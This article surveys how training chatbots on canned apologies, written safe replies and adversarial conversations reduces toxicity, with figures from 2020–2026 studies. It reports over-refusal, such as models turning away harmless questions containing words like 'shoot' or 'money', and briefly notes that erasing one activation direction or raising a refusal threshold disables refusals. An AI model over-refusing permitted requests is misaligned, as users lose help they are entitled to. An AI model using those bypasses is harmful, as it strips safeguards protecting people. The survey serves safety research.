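# Fine-tuning chatbots on safe replies, canned sentences and adversarial conversations to reduce toxicity

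## How a chatbot learns toxic replies and how training data can change them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Modern chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. When that text is human conversation, the model learns insults and also learns to agree with people who are being insulting. Toxicity means language likely to insult, demean, threaten or distress someone, judged in the context of the conversation.

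Developers can fight toxicity by blocking words, running a second program that checks every message, or changing the examples the chatbot learns from. They usually do the last by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. That dataset may contain safe replies that people wrote for particular conversations, a fixed sentence that roughly fits any conversation, or conversations in which people tried hard to make the chatbot misbehave.

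Some users deliberately try to provoke toxic replies. Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a nineteen-year-old American, on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later, after users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Many of those posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, but Tay also denied the Holocaust when asked whether it had happened. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) take Tay as proof that any chatbot open to the public has to withstand deliberate attack. They also cite a 2015 study by Hill and colleagues, who found almost thirty times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. A model trained only on polite conversation will receive many messages unlike anything in its training data.

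Tay and its successors up to about 2022 were social chatbots, built only for conversation. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, most people have met chatbots as general assistants that answer questions, draft text and write code. Some of the methods carried over. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024) modelled their procedure on ChatGPT's. They fine-tuned a small social chatbot on example conversations, including the hostile ones that Xu and colleagues had collected, and then trained it further against a program that scores replies. Assistants can fail in more ways than social chatbots. They receive requests for help with harmful acts as well as insults, and they can over-refuse, which means turning away a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one. The figures below, nearly all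 from 2020 and 2021, show how a kind of training data affects a model, but they don't indicate how often current assistants insult people.

### The training pair and the loss

A dialogue model learns from pairs. Each pair has a context, the turns of a conversation so far, and a target reply, the reply that the model is to imitate. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, trained Facebook's social chatbot BlenderBot by minimising the standard likelihood loss:

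$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the context and *y* is the target reply, which the software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). |*y*| is the number of tokens, *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *y_{<t}* is all the tokens before it. θ is the model's adjustable numbers, of which the version of BlenderBot most relevant here has 2.7 billion. The term *p_θ*(*y_t* | *x*, *y_{<t}*) is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the context and the reply so far. A token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the total loss.

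The formula does not take into account whether *y* is a decent thing to say, so training pushes the model toward an insult as strongly as toward a kind reply of equal probability. Roller and colleagues used the same loss at both stages and changed only the training pairs. The first stage used 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, each a comment with the thread that led up to it. The second used much smaller sets of conversations meant to teach personality, empathy and the use of knowledge.

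Developers can therefore change a chatbot's replies by changing its training data. If they replace the reply *y* in a training pair, the same formula makes the new reply more likely. The old reply becomes less likely because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. However, the loss has no term for directly marking a reply as bad. A preference pair (two replies to one context, one marked as better) supplies that information but requires a different loss.

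### What there is to imitate

Researchers measure the toxicity of a dataset with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels an utterance or conversation as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues ran one on human replies, and it flagged 16.5% of those on Reddit and 3.9% of those in ConvAI2, a set of conversations between crowdworkers (people paid online by the task) who were told not to use toxic language. They then had models reply to contexts from the same two sources.

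| Who wrote the replies | Flagged, Reddit contexts | Flagged, ConvAI2 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| Model trained on Reddit alone | 19.3% | 8.1% |
| BlenderBot: the Reddit model after fine-tuning on crowdworkers' chat | 10.0% | 1.8% |

The model trained on Reddit gave toxic replies slightly more often than Reddit users did. In politer conversations, its rate was about twice that of the human speakers, which suggests that it carried over toxicity learned from Reddit. Fine-tuning on the politer conversations lowered both rates, even before any examples written for safety were added. A classifier labeled the replies and made some mistakes, but the gaps are wide.

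Chatbots can also learn to agree with offensive comments by imitating human replies. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads for offensiveness and stance (whether each comment agrees with the ones before it). Human replies agreed with 42% of offensive comments and only 13% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that users who dislike an offensive comment tend not to reply, so the replies available for training come disproportionately from people who liked it. Two models in the study, DialoGPT and GPT-3, were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

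Training data may not be the only cause of toxic replies. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, point out that design choices can amplify bias in the data, and that developers usually score chatbots on how human or engaging they seem, which leaves out safety.

### Toxicity with and without toxic words

Villate-Castillo and colleagues distinguish three forms of toxicity. Explicit toxicity consists of slurs, threats and direct insults. Implicit toxicity works through insinuation or stereotype without such words, so a reader may need some cultural knowledge to recognize it. Toxicity in context occurs when a reply is toxic only because of the conversation around it. Dinan and colleagues give the example "I agree with you!", which is friendly unless the previous speaker has said something hateful. They name this failure after ELIZA,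 an early chatbot that turned users' sentences back at them, and they name another failure, generating new abuse, after the chatbot Tay.

Removing threads with offensive phrases from training data addresses only explicit toxicity. DialoGPT's developers did this, and Baheti and colleagues found profanity in just 3% of its offensive replies, compared with 40% of GPT-3's. But DialoGPT still gave offensive replies to 179 of the 2,000 test threads.

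Classifiers also miss some unsafe messages. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) introduced a dataset of replies that are unsafe in context, which existing detectors often missed. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) asked people to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. These messages contained less profanity and relied more on figures of speech, negation and knowledge of the world. Classifiers were better at detecting offensive language in dialogue when they could use the preceding turns.

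Checking only the user's messages for toxicity isn't enough, because a chatbot can give a toxic reply to a harmless message. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) sorts pairs of messages and replies into four groups by whether each is toxic, and concentrates on this case.

Human judges often disagree about whether a comment is offensive and what stance it takes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the crowdworkers used by Baheti and colleagues reached 0.42 on offensiveness and 0.22 on stance. The researchers labeled a comment offensive if at least two of five workers thought it was. Any dataset of "safe" replies depends on a similar rule at some stage.

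### One exchange, treated five ways

Xu and colleagues print a short exchange in which one speaker says they hate everyone and asks whether that is acceptable. The other replies, in effect, that the hatred is mutual. Here is how each approach would handle the exchange (the written safe reply is an invented example).

| Approach | Context | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | The remark about hating everyone | Hatred in return |
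| Remove | None | None |
| Canned reply | Unchanged | A fixed apology for not knowing what to say |
| Non sequitur | Unchanged | An offer to talk about something else, with a topic from a list |
| Written safe reply | Unchanged | "That sounds like a rough day. Did somebody upset you?" |
| Adversarial conversation | The remark, then more turns of provocation | Whatever the chatbot answers, with a label of safe or unsafe |

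Removing a pair takes its terms out of the loss, so the model learns nothing from the exchange, good or bad, about how to answer a hostile remark. The next three approaches keep the hostile context and change only the reply, *y*. A program can insert a canned reply or a non sequitur wherever a classifier raises a flag, but writing a safe reply requires a person or a capable model to work out what the speaker meant.

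Xu and colleagues used a classifier to flag a training pair if either the last message of the context or the target reply looked unsafe. This rule also removes or overwrites patient, sensible replies to ugly remarks, because the remark alone is enough to flag the pair.

Collecting adversarial conversations requires a working chatbot. In the procedure of Xu and colleagues, a crowdworker chats with the bot for 14 turns, tries to provoke it, and marks each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then check the labels. The conversations show where the chatbot fails, but they don't include the replies it should have given. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the peer-reviewed account of the work, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) used the conversations to train a safety classifier for a two-stage system, in which the classifier checks the chatbot's inputs and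 outputs while it runs. A developer who wants baked-in safety, meaning safe behaviour trained into the chatbot itself so that it needs no classifier when it runs, still has to choose a canned reply, a non sequitur or a written reply as the safe target for every reply that went wrong.

### Scoring classifiers and chatbots

Precision (*P*) is the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. If a safety classifier has low precision, it interrupts harmless conversation. Recall (*R*) is the share of the truly unsafe items that it flags, so low recall lets toxicity through. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which stays low if either is low. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot sensitive topics, and its results show why both measures are necessary. On politics it had 88% precision and 89% recall. On sexual content and dating, precision was still 78% but recall was 32%,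 so most of its flags were right but it missed about two thirds of the relevant items. A developer can trade precision for recall, or the reverse, by changing the threshold at which the classifier flags an item.

The easiest way to measure the safety of the chatbot itself is the classifier firing rate, the share of its replies that a safety classifier flags. Xu and colleagues measured this rate on 2,000 contexts from each source. The rate is unreliable for two-stage systems, in which a classifier guards the chatbot. If the same classifier also does the scoring, the system necessarily looks perfect, and if a different one does, the result depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are.

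Conversational quality must be measured separately from toxicity, because a chatbot that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond" is inoffensive but useless. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss per token on held-out human conversation, using the same loss function as in training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. Lower is better, but scores are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens. F1 overlap applies the formula above to words, comparing the chatbot's reply with the one a person gave. BlenderBot's score of 0.18 on ConvAI2 is less bad than it sounds, because most messages have many good replies. Both measures reward imitating people, which is also how the chatbot learned toxic replies.

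Xu and colleagues measured engagingness by showing crowdworkers two conversations, each with a different chatbot, and asking "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The crowdworkers preferred BlenderBot to DialoGPT by 76 to 24.

The OK rate is the share of a chatbot's replies that human judges consider safe. Xu and colleagues took 180 adversarial conversations that they had kept out of training, had each model reply at a chosen point, and gave every reply to three judges. BlenderBot's OK rate was 55.0%, although the classifier flagged only 1.8% of its replies in polite chat. A safety figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the chatbot was talking to. The Reddit model, which was much ruder than BlenderBot in ordinary use, scored 57.2%. The difference between the two scores is only four replies, and chance alone could move either score by about seven points,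 so the result isn't evidence that the Reddit model was safer under attack.

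## The case for canned sentences

A canned sentence is the easiest safe reply to put into a training pair because a developer can write it without knowing the conversation. The developer can check the wording once, and a chatbot that reproduces it exactly can't add an insult. Fine-tuning trains the chatbot itself to use the sentence, so someone who downloads the model has no separate filter to delete.

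Of the advantages of canned sentences, scale is the hardest to get any other way. When Xu and colleagues filtered the Reddit data for a set of smaller models, about 30% of the pairs had a flagged last message or a flagged reply. At that rate, BlenderBot's 1.5 billion Reddit pairs would need roughly 450 million new replies. No team of writers could produce that many, but a program can insert a canned sentence as the reply in every flagged pair.

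Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a separate safety classifier is harder to share, needs more computing power, and becomes unsafe if somebody leaves the classifier out. The extra computing looks minor, since their smaller classifier had 256 million parameters and the chatbot had 2.7 billion. The more serious problem is that anyone can download an open model and run it without the classifier, which takes almost no skill.

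Behaviour trained into a model takes more work to remove, but perhaps not much more. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited in *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), found that erasing a single direction in a model's internal activations made it consistently answer harmful requests. Baked-in safety therefore protects against careless users of an open model more than against determined ones. It also gives the developer less flexibility, because a baked-in model has to be retrained, whereas a two-stage system improves as soon as it gets a better classifier.

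### Scripts in earlier assistants

Scripted replies are much older than neural chatbots. Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, trace conversation with machines back to ELIZA, which matched patterns and substituted words. By 2019 researchers were comparing scripts for answering users who abuse an assistant.

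Xu and colleagues summarise three studies of how chatbots can reply to abusive users. Chin and colleagues compared an evasive script ("Sorry, I didn't catch that") with an apologetic, emotional one and one that insulted the user back. People enjoyed the apologetic bot most and responded to it less negatively. Curry and Rieser studied replies to sexual harassment, including polite refusals, jokes and non-committal answers, and found that people's preferences depended on the kind of harassment. Paranjape and colleagues measured whether users offended again after each kind of reply, using a chatbot they had deployed for the Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational systems. Avoiding the subject and adding a prompt that used the person's name worked best, ahead of asking users why they had made the remark, confronting them or empathising with them.

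The Alexa Prize result is the best early evidence for a template because it records what users did next. The three groups implemented their scripts differently, so their results are hard to compare. They used a classifier or a set of rules to determine when a program should print a script, and none of them trained a model to produce the scripts.

### The two templates

Xu and colleagues tested two templates, first as the output of a two-stage system and then as training targets. Their canned reply says "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and then thanks the user for sharing and talking. They used this one reply throughout, although they say a developer could choose from a set.

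The researchers' non sequitur is "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", followed by a suggested topic. A program picks the topic at random from 1,087 that they judged safe. The topics come from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about encyclopaedia subjects. Their examples include paddleboarding, Cheetos and Piccadilly Circus.

In the two-stage system, the template goes into the conversation history like any other reply, so if the user accepts the offer to discuss paddleboarding, the chatbot can continue from there. Neither template describes the user's message as offensive, so using one by mistake is awkward but doesn't accuse anyone. The apology can still have a badly wrong tone, since it thanks users for whatever they have just shared.

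### Baking the template in

The procedure that Xu and colleagues call baking in the safety layer has five steps.

1. Train a safety classifier. They used about 150,000 comments from a Wikipedia dataset on personal attacks, 8,000 offensive examples collected for dialogue, and 16,000 examples written to fool earlier classifiers.
2. Run the classifier over the last turn of the context and over the target reply in every training pair.
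3. If it flags either one, replace the target reply with a template. Leave the context as it was, including any insult in it.
4. Keep the changed and unchanged pairs in separate pools, and choose how often training draws from each. This choice is the sampling weight.
5. Train with the usual likelihood loss.

Keeping the hostile context matters because Xu and colleagues observed that their models often copied words from the input, so a model that hasn't been trained on insults might repeat one. The separate pools matter because toxic source data could otherwise fill the training data with canned sentences.

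They applied the procedure to the 2.7-billion-parameter model in two ways. The first, which took less compute, was to fine-tune the finished BlenderBot on a mix of ordinary conversations and changed pairs. The second was to train a new model from scratch, with non sequiturs included from the first stage, and then fine-tune it.

### What happened to the 2.7-billion-parameter model

The results below are from 2020. "Flagged" is how often the classifier fired, and "template" is the share of replies in which the model used its canned reply or non sequitur. "Second classifier" means that a different classifier, trained partly on an earlier classifier's labels, chose which pairs to change.

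| Model | Flagged, Reddit | Template, Reddit | Flagged, ConvAI2 | Template, ConvAI2 | F1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, no safety training | 10.0% | none | 1.8% | none | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned, canned reply | 1.8% | 50.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.189 |
| Fine-tuned, non sequitur | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.187 |
| Fine-tuned, non sequitur, second classifier | 1.6% | 53.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.189 |
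| From scratch, non sequitur | 0.1% | 97.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.173 |

On Reddit contexts, fine-tuning reduced the firing rate from 10.0% to 1.8% with the canned apology and to 0.9% with the non sequitur. In ConvAI2's polite conversations, the fine-tuned models almost never used a canned sentence, and their replies overlapped with human replies slightly more than BlenderBot's did. Crowdworkers found the non sequitur more engaging than the apology, so Xu and colleagues used it in their later experiments.

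Other simple methods were much less effective. Labeling each training example "safe" or "unsafe" and then always giving the model the "safe" label when it generated replies reduced the Reddit figure only to 8.0%. Blocking offensive words during generation left it at 9.1% with one word list and 7.9% with another.

The scoring is only partly circular, because newer classifiers selected the pairs to change and an older one, published in 2019, counted the flagged replies. But the old and new classifiers shared much of their training data, so they probably missed some of the same toxic text.

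The fall in the firing rate also needs careful interpretation, because templates are safe by construction. The fine-tuned model with the canned reply used it for about half of the Reddit contexts, which would have halved the rate if done at random. If the model composed all the flagged replies itself, 3.6% of its own replies were flagged. The same calculation gives 2.7% for the fine-tuned non sequitur model. Both are well below BlenderBot's 10.0%, so random use of templates can't explain the whole improvement. Some of it must come from the model using templates in the nastiest conversations, as the developers wanted.

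### The sampling weight

A developer can control how cautious the model is by changing how often training draws from the changed pairs. Xu and colleagues tried several weights for each template and measured the results on Reddit contexts.

| Weight on changed pairs | Canned reply: template | Canned reply: flagged | Non sequitur: template | Non sequitur: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
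| 0.2 | 45.8% | 2.2% | not tried | not tried |
| 0.3 | 50.4% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | 50.9% | 2.2% | not tried | not tried |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 1.4% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 | 83.4% | 0.4% | 49.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | not tried | not tried | 66.1% | 0.9% |

They chose a weight of 0.3 for the canned reply and 1.5 for the non sequitur. At a weight of 1.0, the model used the canned reply in only 2.3% of ConvAI2 contexts, but it answered five in six Reddit messages with an apology, although most Reddit messages are not abusive. A developer who tested the model only on polite conversation might wrongly conclude that a high weight has almost no drawbacks.

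The model trained from scratch changed the subject in 97.2% of Reddit contexts but only 0.4% of ConvAI2 contexts. Its 0.1% firing rate on Reddit therefore means very little, since a program that always printed the non sequitur would score about as well. The model may have learned to recognise Reddit's style of writing instead of toxicity. Its OK rate under attack was 68.3%, lower than the fine-tuned non sequitur model's 75.6%, which fits that explanation.

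Developers still have to guard against this kind of shortcut. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the researchers added short harmless requests to their safety dataset, such as one-sentence instructions to write or explain something. Without these, nearly every short request in the safety data would have led to a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse requests because they were short.

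### What the model is learning

A canned reply is a simpler training target than an ordinary one because its wording is fixed. The model only has to learn when to use it, rather than which of many possible sentences suits the context. In the formula below, *T* is the canned reply and *x* is the context.

Suppose that the classifier flags a share *c*(*x*) of the training pairs with contexts like *x*, and that training draws changed pairs *r* times as often as they naturally occur. The loss is then lowest when

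$$p_\theta(T \mid x) = \frac{r\,c(x)}{r\,c(x) + 1 - c(x)}$$

The sampling weight has the same role as *r*, though on a different scale. If the classifier flags 30% of similar pairs and *r* is 1, the best probability for the template is 0.30. If *r* is 3, it is about 0.56. The formula depends on the classifier's flags and the weight, not on whether the conversation is really toxic. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe the method as distilling the classifier into the chatbot.

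Beam search can make the canned reply even more common. BlenderBot uses this method to choose its words, keeping the ten most probable partial replies as it builds a sentence and favouring the most probable complete one. Suppose the canned reply has a probability of 0.1. The other 0.9 is spread over a huge number of other replies, perhaps none with a probability above 0.01, so the search will tend to choose the canned reply.

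The non sequitur's 1,087 topics share the same 0.1, so each version gets about 0.0001. That would explain why, at a weight of 0.1, the canned reply appeared in 17.1% of Reddit contexts and the non sequitur in only 0.2%. It would also help explain why templates appeared at a higher rate than the roughly 30% at which a classifier flags Reddit pairs. This is an inference from how beam search works, and Xu and colleagues did not test it.

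Because the model imitates the classifier, it learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses an insult, the insult stays in the data as a training target. If it flags a harmless message, a good reply is lost and the model learns to apologise for no reason. The smaller of the new classifiers had an F1 score of 90.7 out of 100 on standard offensive messages, 80.4 on messages written to fool classifiers, and 61.0 on hostile conversations with chatbots. The errors can also affect some speakers more than others. Xu and colleagues cite research by Sap and co-workers, who found an association between features of African American English and toxicity in widely used hate-speech datasets. A chatbot trained on labels from such data could change the subject more often when speakers of that dialect talk to it.

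The rule in the third step can also teach the chatbot to deflect harmless messages. The classifier checks both the last message and the target reply, but the finished chatbot receives only the messages. If the last message was harmless and only the reply was toxic, the chatbot is still trained to deflect that message.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests more directly what a repeated sentence teaches a model. Kim and Kim fine-tuned small language models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. When those replies contained only a stock refusal, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 3% of harmful requests in one test set and 2% in another. So 256 short refusals were enough to make the model reliably turn down openly harmful requests, which is a strong point in favour of templates.

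Kim and Kim then tested which cues trigger a refusal. In one version of the data, they put the refusal sentence only in replies to requests containing the word "shoot", about 51 of the 256, and the other replies gave an explanation without it. Compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as taking a photograph, fell from 88% to 72%. They got similar drops with "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal". The model had learned to connect the refusal sentence with particular words as well as with harm. The effect was not limited to the chosen word, however. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusal sentence had been paired with one of the other words.

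A fixed phrase can have this effect even when it contains no refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, compliance with one set of harmless but alarming-looking questions fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase appeared only in replies to harmful requests, so it could mark those requests just as a fixed refusal can. Varying the refusal sentence reduced the problem. When an explanation followed the refusal, compliance was 39% with a single fixed sentence and 55% with 15 different ones.

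### From the apology to the stock refusal

The stock refusals of modern assistants clearly descend from the canned reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) quotes a typical one from OpenAI's o3, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." BlenderBot apologizes and claims not to know what to say, whereas o3 openly declines the request. The training idea is similar, because OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want.

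Yuan and colleagues consider that approach appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4, but too blunt for later ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI used three kinds of example answers: a full answer, a limited answer that stays general, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. Only the third kind contains the old refusal, with more text around it.

Some researchers still use fixed templates almost exactly as Xu and colleagues did. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) pairs every harmful training request with a refusal drawn at random from a list of 20, such as "I can't assist with that." The researchers used several refusals so that the model would not overfit to one. They also included two harmless requests for every harmful one. Templates suited the experiment because they held the replies constant while the researchers compared ways of choosing the harmful requests.

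The sampling weight has a modern equivalent too. Jain and colleagues explain that developers usually adjust how often a model refuses by changing the share of refusals in its training data and then training it again. They suspect that too large a share caused Llama 2's chat model to refuse too much. Their alternative is to put a special marker token at the start of every refusal during training and a different one at the start of every ordinary answer. When the model runs, it starts a refusal only if the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a threshold *T*:

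$$p_\theta(\text{refusal marker} \mid x) > T$$

Lowering the threshold *T* makes the model refuse more often, with no new training. The threshold makes explicit the yes-or-no decision behind the canned reply. It also gives up some of the protection that the open-model argument calls for, because anyone who controls *T* can raise it until the refusals stop.

The share of refusals in the training data can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues for the estimate that when about 5% of training pairs are refusals, a model will often answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using 4,000 safety examples alongside 822,000 conversations about using software tools. These models are much more capable than BlenderBot, and the examples teach them when to refuse requests, so the numbers don't show how few templates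 would stop a social chatbot from exchanging insults.

Developers now have alternatives to templates even at the scale where templates were once the only option. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset for which a language model turned the most harmful web pages into dialogues where an assistant refuses and briefly explains why. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests adding such refusals at different points in a model's initial training. This resembles the from-scratch experiment of 2020, except that each refusal responds to a particular request.

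Developers still use classifiers, but for a different job. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), they first gave the model a short piece of reasoning about why a request might be unsafe, and later used a classifier to discard the model's unsafe replies rather than to decide where to insert a canned reply.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses canned refusals as bad examples. For harmless prompts, the developers built preference pairs with a normal, helpful reply as the better one and a templated refusal as the worse one. Templates make it easy to produce any number of over-refusals, which the developers can then train the model to avoid.

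## The case for safe replies written for the conversation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone. Offering to talk about paddleboarding would be a terrible answer. *PROSOCIALDIALOG* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) shows three models of the time, including BlenderBot and GPT-3, condoning the user's silence, which is no better. A safe reply written for the conversation could ask what happened and urge the user to call for help next time.

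Canned replies avoid harm by not engaging, but some remarks need an answer. Someone who repeats a stereotype may never have heard a good objection to it, and someone the chatbot has just insulted probably wants an apology. Kim and colleagues argue that a system that avoids anything flagged as unsafe may also block harmless conversations about race or gender, shutting out the people those subjects affect most. They add that a neutral answer to a bigoted remark can come across as approval.

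Replies written for the conversation also teach a model more than when to decline to engage. If the target reply explains why false fire alarms are dangerous, the model learns that explanation too.

It is less clear whether a thoughtful reply changes how people behave. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which empathetic replies reduced offensive speech more than the alternatives did, but in the Alexa Prize study, avoiding the subject worked better than empathy. The research below doesn't settle this because it measured the replies, not what real users did after reading them.

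### Who wrote the replies, and who checked them

ProsocialDialog contains 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something objectionable and the other tries to change their mind. GPT-3 drafted the objectionable side and crowdworkers wrote the answers. The researchers split the work this way because no large collection of such conversations existed, and because writing toxic messages can harm the writer.

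The conversations began with short descriptions of bad behaviour and prejudiced posts from three existing datasets. GPT-3 turned the descriptions into first-person remarks, then generated a question in response and the first speaker's answer. A crowdworker chose one or two applicable rules of thumb, or made up new ones, and wrote a reply based on them. GPT-3 then generated the first speaker's next turn, and a worker answered again, up to six turns in total. Workers had instructions to show empathy where they could and to suggest something better to do, instead of only criticising.

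One of the published conversations starts with a plan for a prank. The first column paraphrases the prankster and the last paraphrases the answers.

| Remark | Safety label | Rule of thumb | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to cause a panic by pulling the fire alarm as a prank | Needs caution | "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire." | That's a mean way to waste your time, and you should drop the idea |
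| Agrees, and wonders what they were thinking | Casual | None | It's a crime, it disrupts people's lives and it wastes the fire department's resources |
| Decides that it's too much work and might make someone angry | Casual | None | Glad you changed your mind. People who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one |

The second reply is a lecture to someone who has already backed down, although the instructions were to offer encouragement at that point. Still, the conversation includes reasons for the rule, one of which the prankster may not have thought of.

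Other workers proofread each conversation, and three more looked for replies that were incoherent, harsh or accusatory. If any of the three complained, the conversation was sent back, which happened to 13.9% of conversations in the first round and 3.5% in the second. Three workers also labelled each of the first speaker's remarks as casual, needing caution, or needing intervention by a human, as in a medical emergency. If even one worker voted for intervention, the remark got that label, because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm.

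In ProsocialDialog the user misbehaves. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) started from the opposite situation, where a speaker has said something unsafe and the other person objects. The researchers took 7,049 four-turn excerpts, each ending in an unsafe message, from the adversarial conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected. One group of crowdworkers wrote objections, and another wrote replies that accepted the objection politely and moved the conversation on. Three judges then considered whether each reply would lead to a more civil conversation, and the researchers kept the 7,881 of 11,246 replies that at least two judges approved.

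Neither dataset pairs an unsafe reply with a better reply to the same message. *SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) provides such pairs in Chinese, using 160,000 exchanges from the social network Weibo. Three of seven annotators reviewed each exchange. They marked unsafe replies, highlighted the words responsible and wrote safe alternatives, avoiding answers such as "Ok" that would end the conversation. At least one annotator considered the reply unsafe in 26,847 exchanges. A researcher checked 100 exchanges from each batch of 10,000 and returned the whole batch if more than 5% contained an error.

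### Borrowing a reply instead of writing one

Writing all these replies takes a lot of people. In *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead looked for safe replies already in the data. Their method, TEMP, assumes that most people answer a given kind of message decently, and that the unsafe answers are few and unlike one another.

TEMP first groups conversations with similar contexts. Within each group it sorts the replies into clusters by meaning, then picks a replacement for each reply, favouring the largest clusters. In its basic form, the probability of choosing cluster *i* is

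$$q_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}$$

where *m_i* is the cluster's share of the replies and *τ*, the temperature, controls how strongly the method favours big clusters. Suppose three clusters hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the replies, and the insults are all in the smallest. With *τ* at 0.1, TEMP draws from the largest cluster 94.6% of the time and from the smallest only 0.6% of the time. A small language model then learns to turn each original reply into its replacement. In the version with no safety labels at all, nobody has to say which replies were bad.

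The label-free version's weak point is its assumption that most training replies are safe. Liang and colleagues trained it on data with different amounts of unsafe material, then tested it on replies that were all unsafe. It made 78% of the test replies safe when 4% of the training replies were unsafe, 62% when 10% were, and 44% when 30% were. Since a classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies on Reddit, the method could work poorly on the data that most needs repair.

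A second version uses a classifier to remove unsafe replies before borrowing begins. The researchers compared it with templates, and neither approach was consistently safer. On the human-labelled test data, using the same classifier, templates made 78.0% of replies safe and borrowed replies 76.2%. The figures were 63.7% and 59.9% for BlenderBot's replies, and 73.7% and 76.0% for DialoGPT's. Borrowed replies scored much higher on engagingness, 49.9 against 26.8 on the test data. However, the researchers measured engagingness with a model that detects positive sentiment, and people don't necessarily want to answer a cheerful reply.

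They also report that TEMP cut offensive replies by 84% to 89% in systems that handle tasks such as bookings. The "offensive" element here was a harmless marker word they had inserted into the training data. The result shows that TEMP can remove a rare pattern, but it is weak evidence that TEMP would reduce real abuse.

### Teaching a chatbot to disagree

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the Reddit model underlying BlenderBot on ProsocialDialog, mixed with six sets of ordinary conversation, to produce a chatbot named Prost. They trained one version to write only the reply and another to write a rule of thumb before the reply, so that the model had to state the norm before applying it.

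They then tested Prost on offensive Reddit comments from Baheti and colleagues' dataset, which it had not seen in fine-tuning, and used classifiers to label the answers. Instruct GPT-3 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Disagreed | Agreed | Flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
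| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule then reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

BlenderBot agreed with nearly a quarter of the comments. Both newer models avoided this mainly by staying neutral, which they did in at least 90% of their answers. Prost disagreed far more often when it wrote the rule before its reply, which suggests that both the rules and the examples of good replies matter.

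The same version appears to score badly in the last column. Kim and colleagues think the classifier often misclassified objections as insults, since a reply such as "it's wrong to call those people animals" contains the same words as the insult. They found negations in 88% of that version's replies, compared with 72% for the other version. This makes their explanation plausible, but people would have to read the flagged replies to confirm it.

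Crowdworkers also compared the models on 400 ProsocialDialog conversations held out from training. They preferred Prost to Instruct GPT-3 overall by 59% to 20%, and the rest were ties. Prost had a large advantage here because it had trained on thousands of similar conversations, while Instruct GPT-3 hadn't trained on any.

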